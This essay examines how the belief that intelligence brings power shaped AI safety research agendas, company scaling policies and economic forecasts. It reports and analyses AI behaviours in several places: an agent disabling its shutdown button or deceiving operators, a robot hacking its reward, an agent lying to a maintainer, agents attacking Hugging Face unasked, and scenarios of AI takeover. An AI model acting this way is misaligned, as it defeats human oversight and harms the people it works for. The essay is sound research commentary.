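Much of the work that safety researchers describe in their research agendas, the documents in which they explain which problems to work on and why, needs only the weak form of the belief. The conversion claim also seems to suggest what research could prevent these scenarios, and some researchers reasoned roughly as follows. If one system could gain control of everything, people need to get its goals right before they switch it on. If the danger comes from intelligence, researchers should measure how capable AI is becoming. And if a superintelligence would push governments and courts aside, there is little point in studying them.

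### One agent and its goals

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a plan with six supporting papers, on subjects from decision theory to how an AI could learn human values. The plan, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), begins with the claim that intelligence brings power. It argues that intelligence let humans shape the world, so a superintelligent system would probably develop tools and strategies that give it "extraordinary power". A later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), makes the same argument but replaces this phrase with the milder "exerting control".

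Soares and Fallenstein reasoned that an agent can achieve nearly any goal better with more resources. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take resources from people, deceive its operators and resist attempts to change it. They concluded that researchers had to solve three problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it receives, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. They called this last property corrigibility.

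People can correct an ordinary program by shutting it down and rewriting it, but a superintelligence might acquire new hardware or create other agents to carry on its work. MIRI studied a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for finishing its work and none for being shut down. It has a reason to disable the button. If its designers instead offer 12 points for a shutdown, it has a reason to press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, proposed making the agent indifferent, which in this example means giving it 10 points either way. But an indifferent agent has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and Fallenstein considered the proposal only a partial solution.

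Specifying good goals is hard for a different reason. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but a program can learn to recognise them from examples, and perhaps an AI could learn human values in the same way. But it might learn the wrong lesson. If people show it many happy humans labelled "good", it might conclude that they value human-shaped dolls that imitate happiness. To avoid this, it would have to notice that the examples fit both interpretations and ask which one people meant.

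The agenda also covers how an AI could trust a successor it designs, a problem that matters mainly to people who expect an intelligence explosion. The AI can't check the successor by working out everything it would do, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It also can't simply prove that the successor reasons correctly. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that trusts only formal proofs therefore has trouble justifying trust in a successor that reasons the way it does.

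All this work is most urgent if at least the middle form of the belief is true. If people could always regain control, they could release an AI with flawed goals, see what went wrong and fix it. But MIRI used other criteria to choose these particular problems. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that they could make progress on right away, that few other people were studying, whose solutions would make AI safer rather than just more capable, and that people could not safely leave to later AI systems. They omitted program verification, which they thought crucial, because many researchers were already working on it. Most of the problems they chose were theoretical, because nobody had a design for smarter-than-human AI to experiment on.

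### The same problems in a cleaning robot

In 2016, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed an agenda based on the machine learning of the time. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were concerned with accidents, in which a system that people built for one purpose does something harmful that they did not intend. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

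- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route.
- Reward hacking: it gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to tell a lost phone from rubbish without constantly asking people.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts the wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

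A robot can do all of this without being superintelligent. Amodei and colleagues wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that invoking them can make the discussion too speculative.

Yet several of their problems are close to MIRI's. Both groups worried that an agent would interfere with its own reward signal and looked for ways to limit its effect on the world. One idea was to penalise the agent for having too much influence, measured by its empowerment. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions could carry about the future state of its surroundings. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and would gain more if it had a key.

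Empowerment turned out to be a poor measure of power because it reflects how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, rather than how much harm it can do. If an agent's only choice is whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses, it has one bit of empowerment, because it has only two options. If someone nearby writes down everything an agent does, its empowerment is as high as it can be, even if nobody ever reads the notes. Penalizing empowerment might even lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

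The overlap shows that people can arrive at much of MIRI's agenda without the conversion claim, but Amodei and colleagues may still have accepted it. One of them, Christiano, had already written about how an AI might come to dominate the world. They also had good reason to avoid the subject. Olah (2016) complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the blog post announcing their agenda, that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. Ariel Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, recalls watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers kept insisting that talks cover only short-term issues.

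Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the same habit more generally. Most research that might help prevent human extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems. A research agenda is therefore better evidence of what a project needs to assume than of what its researchers believe.

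The smaller problems also occur in practice. *Concrete Problems* used a fictional robot for its examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) found a real case of each of three of those problems, to look for difficulties that the original definitions missed.

### Measuring capability

Many researchers, including those at METR, now test what AI systems can do. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. AI companies have since tied some of their safeguards to such tests. This work fits the idea that danger grows with intelligence, but how much power the tested abilities would give a system depends on the rest of the world.

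*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Bostrom's institute, contrasts Bostrom's "superpowers" with "supercapabilities", which only have to be enormous by present standards. If ten companies each have an AI that can hack far better than any human, all ten AIs have the supercapability, but none has the superpower, because none outdoes the rest of the world combined. A test of a single model can detect only the supercapability. To find out whether the model could overpower everyone else, a researcher would also have to know what other AIs can do and how well people have defended their computers.

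Critch and Krueger start from "prepotent" AI rather than superintelligence. They define it as AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop even if they all agreed to try. They suggest that an AI might be prepotent if it could do science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined, copy itself too fast for anyone to intervene, or manipulate nations into giving up their resources. A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself because it only has to get past the immune system. A test of general reasoning might therefore miss a dangerous AI, and a high score on one would not prove that an AI is prepotent.

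Some capability tests don't depend on AI gaining power. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a language model will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. The person asking would supply the laboratory and the motive, so even the weak form of the belief is more than enough to justify the test.

### Institutions and many AIs

The idea that governments and courts would not matter is hard to find in the agendas. Soares and Fallenstein warned that human operators with total control over a superintelligence would create "a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions". They said little more about this, but researchers writing a technical agenda can leave a subject to others without implying that it is pointless.

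Drexler argued that with enough preparation, people could prevent a superintelligence with bad goals from taking over. He expected AI to reach a superintelligent level as a large collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services. A translation program could contain a great deal of knowledge about history and psychology without having any plans of its own. Before more dangerous AI arrived, people could use such services to run contests between simulated attackers and defenders, build defences using far more resources than any likely attacker would have, and detect and stop physical threats. Drexler also doubted that one AI could take control of the world for humanity's benefit, because powerful people and states would probably act first to prevent it.

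This plan directly challenges the middle form of the belief, which depends on others being too slow. But it works only if people build the defences before they need them and accept a great deal of surveillance. It also relies partly on AIs having narrow tasks with a clear end, which, according to Drexler, need not give them a reason to seek resources. The agent that lied to a software maintainer in 2026 was working on a single assigned challenge, so a narrow task is not enough by itself. Drexler accepted that people would want AIs that plan and act in the world, and thought research on agents could help to define safe tasks for them. Four years after the report, he judged that its general picture fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently than he had expected.

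Critch and Krueger gave institutions more weight than MIRI did in its agenda. Only 12 of their 29 research directions concern one person dealing with one AI system. The others involve several AIs, several people or organisations, or both. They reasoned that as soon as one person can hand a task to an AI, others will copy the system, and that many groups will want a say in any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. They still treat loss of control as a serious danger, so researchers can believe in that danger without ignoring institutions.

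The belief that intelligence brings power can even be a reason to study institutions. Bostrom's institute published a research agenda on the governance of AI in 2018, and Forethought has written at length about how institutions should prepare. Technical teams still tend to concentrate on the AI system. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety researchers divided severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focused on the first two. Structural risks arise from the interactions of many people, organisations and AIs. The field has grown varied enough that *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites both a talk by Turing from about 1951 and a paper on "decolonial AI alignment".

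### A close community

Sociologists and other outsiders have asked how the field came to share its ideas. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) draws on work by Ahmed and colleagues, who argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four sites where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, get career advice from people in the same movement, and later use its forums to decide which research to do. This is a plausible account of how a belief spreads, but the study covers only one community, so it can't show that people with other beliefs would have chosen different problems.

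Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes similar ties from the inside. Many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writing helped persuade them to enter the field. A small circle of donors pays for much of the training of new researchers, and people at funders, nonprofits and AI companies are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Transformer, whose main funder is one of those donors, warns that such a group may mistake agreement for evidence. It also reports that researchers value these ties because conferences take months to publish work and many researchers think they have only a few years.

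Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate safety researchers are from people who study AI ethics topics such as bias, fairness and privacy. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then looked at who had written papers together. About 83 percent of collaborations were within one of the two groups, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two groups.

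The gap is real but probably less complete than those figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields. The study also left out papers that appeared only online, where many safety researchers publish. Differences in training can also divide researchers as easily as differences in belief. Someone who knows how to attack an image classifier and someone who interviews people about unfair hiring software may have no reason to write a paper together.

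Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this division makes the field less effective. They think any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They argue that many safety researchers would agree with that definition if asked, but treat such work as marginal in practice. This matters because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge every project on its merits. I think that is right, but people who disagree about the conversion claim will still disagree about where the money should go, because the value of a project on AI takeover depends on how likely a takeover is.

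### What experts disagree about

Severin Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of those who responded were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

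Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. About 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and 35 percent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

No statement in the survey covered the conversion claim directly, but two came close. One was that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which safety researchers gave an average of 3.71 and academics 3.35. The other was that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, which safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 and academics 2.93. The two groups had fairly similar views about the drives an AI might develop, but very different views about whether people could stop it, which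 is the question the middle form depends on.

Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, since all nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh. A group that small, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent the field.

Field also asked how well participants knew certain concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like resources and their own survival. About 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The survey's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 percent, but that can't be right if 37 percent knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned participants tended to know the least about such concepts. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain them better. That might help, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI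 safety, so the others may not be less concerned because they know less.

### Did the belief cause the agendas?

The belief that intelligence brings power clearly had some influence, because Soares and Fallenstein opened their agenda with it and derived the need for corrigible agents from it. It is less clear how much of the field's later work it explains.

Funding can also change what people study, so it is an alternative explanation for researchers' choices. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, while US government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step how a neural network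 produces its answers. But MIRI chose its agenda before Open Philanthropy gave it a grant, and Open Philanthropy said when it made the grant that it had strong reservations about the research. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, also wrote the argument that AIs could defeat humanity by sheer numbers, so some of the funding is better seen as one of the ways the belief shaped research.

Researchers' training and the methods available to them explain their choice of problems better than their beliefs about AI's power do. Christiano contributed to two very different agendas. Soares and Fallenstein cite his work on how to assign probabilities to logical statements, and two years later he was writing about cleaning robots with machine-learning researchers. His view of AI's potential power apparently changed little, as Mowshowitz remarked, but machine learning now offered working systems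 on which to test ideas. Even MIRI added a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, in 2016. Methods also influence what researchers stop working on. Google DeepMind recently pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, and I doubt it did so because it had come to expect less powerful AI.

Caution could also lead people to this work. A researcher who gives the middle form a 5 percent chance of being true may still think it deserves attention, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Field's results suggest that many experts think this way. Since 77 percent wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought people overstate them, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. But caution does not explain why researchers worried about AI in particular rather than other unlikely disasters. They also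 needed some reason to think AI could become extremely powerful.

My best guess is that the belief that intelligence brings power explains why some people began working to prevent AI catastrophe so early, when most academics ignored the subject. It explains much less about which problems they chose. People who shared the belief worked on logic when they had only theory, on reward hacking when they had agents to train, and on institutions when they expected many AIs instead of one.

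### Alignment without the middle form

If only the weak form is true, alignment is still worth working on, because an AI can do damage with power that people have already given it. Amodei and colleagues point out that a system that only makes recommendations can usually do limited harm, while one that controls an industrial process may do harm that people can't correct in time. Christiano's 2019 scenario describes the same problem across a whole society, which hands its work over to AIs and then cannot take it back.

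Some of this research has proved useful in ordinary products. Companies use learning from human feedback to make chatbots helpful, whether or not they expect an AI takeover.

But the weak form would change which problems deserve the most effort. If people can usually notice a mistake and undo it, they don't need a perfect account of human values before they switch an AI on. It would make more sense to work on monitoring AIs, making sure people can still manage without them, and agreeing on who may give them orders. MIRI's theoretical work on superintelligent successors would lose much of its urgency. Alignment would also have to compete for money and researchers with work on privacy, fraud and discrimination, without the argument that everything else depends on solving alignment.

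## What AI companies chose to do

Some people who believed that intelligence brings power founded companies to build the intelligence themselves. Demis Hassabis began looking for investors in DeepMind in 2010. In a conversation at Stanford, he recalled that his business plan had two steps, to "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). Britain had few venture capitalists, and the plan confused the ones he met, but Hassabis said "we really meant it".

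Hassabis meant the second step more modestly than its wording suggests. Read literally, it is about the boldest version of the conversion claim. But by solving intelligence he meant building AGI, and by "everything else" he meant the big questions in science and medicine. He wanted a tool that would help the best scientists make much faster progress. Because the scientists would still supply the laboratories and the budgets, his plan needs only the weak form of the claim.

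DeepMind first had to find money and computing power. It started with a couple of million dollars, and the founders took no salary. For months its learning program could not win a single point at Pong, a very simple video game from the 1970s, and Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. In 2014 he sold the company to Google for about $500 million, although Facebook had offered more. He explains in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that he chose Google mostly for its enormous computing power. But even Google did not have enough for two leading AI projects, which is partly why it merged its two AI research groups under Hassabis in 2023.

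The sale made Elon Musk and Sam Altman fear that Google would monopolise AI, and they helped found OpenAI the following year. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is much narrower than Legg's definition of intelligence, since it covers only work that somebody would pay for. Systems that met this standard could earn a great deal of money more or less by definition, so OpenAI's goal already includes turning intelligence into money, though not using it to gain power in other ways, such as by winning an election.

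In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI would decide which rivals were careful and how close they were, so it could decline to help any of them without breaking the promise.

### The case for being in front

The usual argument for building AI despite thinking it could cause a catastrophe starts from the premise that somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does. Whoever has it first will gain a great deal, perhaps including a lead that nobody else can close. On this view, it is better for careful developers to be in front, which requires them to build it too. OpenAI made part of this case in its charter, arguing that advocacy alone would not be enough and that the company had to be on the cutting edge.

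Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, makes two different arguments for being in front. The first is about countries. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian governments would keep going. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader might pull further ahead. He compares the result to a war between humans and mice, and is not sure that even nuclear weapons would deter the leader. This argument needs something close to the middle form of the belief, though a state that owns an AI can turn intelligence into power much more easily because it already has an army and a treasury.

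The other argument, which Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that a company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff and customers, and its rivals then copy what it does. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The argument does not depend on the conversion claim. Volvo could have made it in 1959, when it let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt.

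Amodei admits that the strategy has conflicting effects, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. This complicates the premise that somebody will build powerful AI soon anyway, since how soon depends partly on how many companies are racing, and the argument for being in front has added to their number. DeepMind's sale helped to bring about OpenAI, and people from OpenAI founded Anthropic. By 2026, with capable competitors in more than one country, a single company's withdrawal would probably cause only a short delay. The premise is more plausible now than when the first companies relied on it, partly because their decisions to build AI brought in more competitors.

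In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone's life, on the grounds that they can do it more safely than the competition, takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a company's efforts to end the race to build the technology matter more than its care in building it. Soares does not claim to know whether it is right to build the technology on those grounds.

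### A country of geniuses

In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei derives a list of risks from the belief that intelligence brings power. He begins by defining "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. He calls millions of copies of it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei thought this might be only one or two years away, largely because AI was already helping to build its successors. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain*, its article on the essay, that AI did 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products.

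He then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when such a country appears. It has 50 million people, all of them far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and they take ten mental steps for every one that anyone else takes. The adviser would have five worries:

- The country might have hostile goals and be able to dominate the world.
- If it followed orders instead, terrorists might use some of its people to cause far more destruction.
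- A dictator or a company that controlled it might use it to seize power.
- Even if it only traded peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- The world might change so fast that something else went badly wrong.

The first worry depends on the middle form of the belief, and the third nearly does if the aim is to control the whole world. The other three depend on much weaker claims. Terrorists would supply their own motives and equipment, and an AI could put people out of work because employers chose to buy it. So anyone who rejects the middle form still has to address at least three of the five worries.

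Amodei thinks a country of AIs would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The best objection he can think of is that the AIs would have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, design new robots, or pay people. He also doubts that different AIs would keep one another in check, because companies train them in similar ways and the training may fail in all of them at once. He treats it as an open question whether an AI would want to take over. He rejects the view that training inevitably makes AIs seek power, and says that people who do not build AI systems often underestimate how easily a neat story about them can turn out wrong. The story about what the AIs could do is also rather neat, but he does not treat it with the same suspicion.

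The word "country" makes the conversion look easier than it is. A country has land, courts, taxes and usually an army, while a data center has a landlord and an electricity bill. Amodei makes a similar point about AI companies, which he ranks among the possible seizers of power. The main thing they lack, he writes, is the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Their AIs would lack the same things. (He had listed other limits on what intelligence can do, such as slow experiments, in an earlier and more hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*.)

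### When precautions begin

AI companies have turned some of these worries into rules. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had similar frameworks. Each company identifies dangerous abilities, sets a capability threshold for each one, and tests its models as they improve. When a model reaches a threshold, or the company can no longer rule out that it has, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or filters on its answers.

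Biological weapons are the clearest example. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements by mid-2025 suggested that language models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 and several later models with stricter protections. These include a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers, which makes up nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

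This kind of test measures conversion fairly directly, since it estimates how much an AI's knowledge improves a person's chance of getting a result. But the danger also depends on things outside the model. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order accepted an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. If all the companies screened their orders properly, the same model would be less dangerous, but its test scores would not change.

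Thresholds are harder to interpret when the worry is that an AI will act on its own. In a report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic judged the risk that their actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a much longer case about newer models. It argues first that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities an AI would need to do serious harm in secret. It also argues that the models probably do not have dangerous goals, and that Anthropic would probably catch many of the harmful things they might try.

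Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but removed nothing.

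If METR is right, the models were safe mostly because they could not do enough damage, and that protection weakens as models improve. METR also examined the danger that AI will automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" in the February version of the section, which METR (2026) reviewed in May, to "low" six months later.

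A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to Anthropic's policy since its previous risk report. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, and Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly drawn lines that "turn out to be silly in retrospect". But outsiders have trouble telling whether a company changed a threshold because it was poorly chosen or because it was inconvenient.

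The most controversial change came in the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The change was almost predictable given the argument for being in front. If a careful company expects less careful rivals to take the lead when it stops, it has a reason not to stop at any threshold, however dangerous the next model might be. A policy of staying in front is compatible with a policy of stopping at a threshold only if rivals have to stop as well.

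### What the companies are buying

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI is betting on the self-improvement loop, but results so far are mixed, so it is uncertain whether the company can meet that date.

Large technology companies are betting much more money. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending. Bloomberg's total covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they take in. Anthropic, which is much smaller, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to a list of complaints that Mowshowitz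 reproduces.

In the takeover scenarios, an AI uses its intelligence to gain resources. AI companies are doing the reverse, using money, chips and electricity to build intelligence, which they hope will earn them more than they spent. Building it has been very expensive so far, and is possible only because thousands of suppliers are willing to sell to them.

The spending also seems to be weak evidence that these companies accept the strong form of the belief, because their leases look more like a bet on a large and lasting business. A company that expected a superintelligence to arrive in 2028 and remake the world within weeks would have little use for a 30-year lease.

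Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants democracies to stop selling them to China. He thinks this could slow China down by a few years, which democracies could use to build AI more carefully. The plan works only if China, one of the world's most powerful states, with an enormous number of good engineers, cannot quickly get round a chip shortage. A newly escaped AI would face much the same shortage, with no army, factories or legal standing. To believe consistently that the shortage would hold back China for years but not the AI, Amodei has to assume that the AI would be far better than the Chinese state at getting hold of scarce things. He may believe this, since the AI geniuses he describes outclass every living statesman. But it is a big assumption, and it is close to the middle form of the belief that intelligence brings power.

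### Belief or business

Dave Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, thinks money is a simpler explanation for what the companies do. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the path of any new technology "bends toward money". A few lightly regulated companies are racing for customers and investors, and Anthropic, which boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion, is currently winning. On this view, explaining why Anthropic builds bigger models doesn't require a theory about intelligence and power.

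Company leaders agree with much of this. McDowell reports that Hassabis told his Stanford audience he worries about a "race to the bottom", and Amodei wrote that even simple attempts at restraint have failed because there are trillions of dollars to be made each year.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI while itself warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped commitments to pause. The company still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026).

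More than 1,000 people signed the statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing Prize winners among them, along with Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an activist known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. These people can hardly agree about how dangerous AI is. Their common complaint seems to be that Anthropic does not act as if it believes its own warnings, and people can share that complaint whether or not they believe the warnings themselves.

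Amodei had already answered many of these charges in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made similar ones. Amodei's reply, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour. The company had supported a Californian AI safety law when regulation was very unpopular, put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of its Mythos model, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Amodei conceded that Anthropic had made some mistakes but defended its overall strategy, arguing that a company at the frontier has far more power to raise other companies' standards.

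By then Amodei had also come to favor slowing AI development. On September 9, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and within days the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his own call. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

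He saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits on the pace of progress among democracies, and then some agreement with authoritarian governments. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

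On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is a substantial step for a company that had sold its first shares eleven days earlier, but it is narrower than the old commitment. A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them in its own research, which is where the self-improvement loop happens.

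It is hard to tell how much the belief still matters. Commercial motives don't explain DeepMind's founding well, since general AI had almost no market in 2010 and Hassabis later turned down the higher offer, but they explain what companies do now much better. Amazon and Oracle are spending enormous sums without any founding theory about superintelligence, and any company in a close race would want more chips and cheaper research. Even choices that hurt a company's business may have commercial motives, because a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, and a slowdown that binds every company benefits whoever is ahead.

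The dropped commitments to pause are also consistent with either motive. A company that cared only about revenue would have dropped them because pausing is expensive, and one that sincerely feared what its rivals would do with powerful AI would have dropped them to stay ahead. A better test would be whether Anthropic ever keeps its best models out of its own research while its rivals carry on. Neither ordinary competition nor the argument for staying ahead could easily explain that decision.

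## The economists' case that scarce inputs hold back growth

AI companies expect intelligence to earn back the trillions of dollars they are spending on it, but many economists expect it to change the economy slowly. They don't necessarily doubt that AI will become very capable. One of them is Charles Jones of Stanford, whose 1995 model of innovation Cunningham and colleagues applied to self-improving AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) describes AI as probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects growth to speed up only gradually because production takes many steps and AI will not improve all of them at once.

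### Weak links

To sell a phone, a company has to design, manufacture and advertise it, get it into shops and look after its customers. Jones uses the iPhone as an example of this in slides for a May 2026 talk. If AI made the design work free, the company would save its design budget and might end up with a better phone, but a factory that could make 1,000 phones a day could still make only 1,000.

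Design and manufacturing are complements, so more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Manufacturing is now the weak link, an essential task that holds back the rest of production.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development around this idea and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rockets of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 cold weather made the seals brittle, they leaked, and the shuttle was lost although nearly everything else on it worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post about a later article by Jones, compares an economy to a car. Some of the car's parts could probably cope with 300 miles an hour, but it can go only as fast as its weakest parts allow.

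Computers are Jones's main historical example. A desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate for long. In earlier work, Aghion, Jones and Jones concluded that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

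### What unlimited software would be worth

Economists often describe output that depends on many tasks with this formula:

Y = (Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and αᵢ is a weight for how much that task matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, here measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another, rather than how well researchers can replace chips.

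If σ is 1/2, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = Σ αᵢ / Yᵢ

Travel times add up in the same way. If a trip takes an hour by train and then an hour on foot, even an infinitely fast train would only cut the total time in half.

In a competitive economy, each task's share of total costs equals its share of this sum. If tasks that make up a share s of costs become free and unlimited, their part of the sum disappears, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Software is about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If the free tasks made up half of all costs, output would double, and if they made up 90 percent, it would rise tenfold.

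For other values of σ below 1, the factor is (1/(1−s)) raised to the power σ/(1−σ). The table shows the resulting output as a multiple of its previous level.

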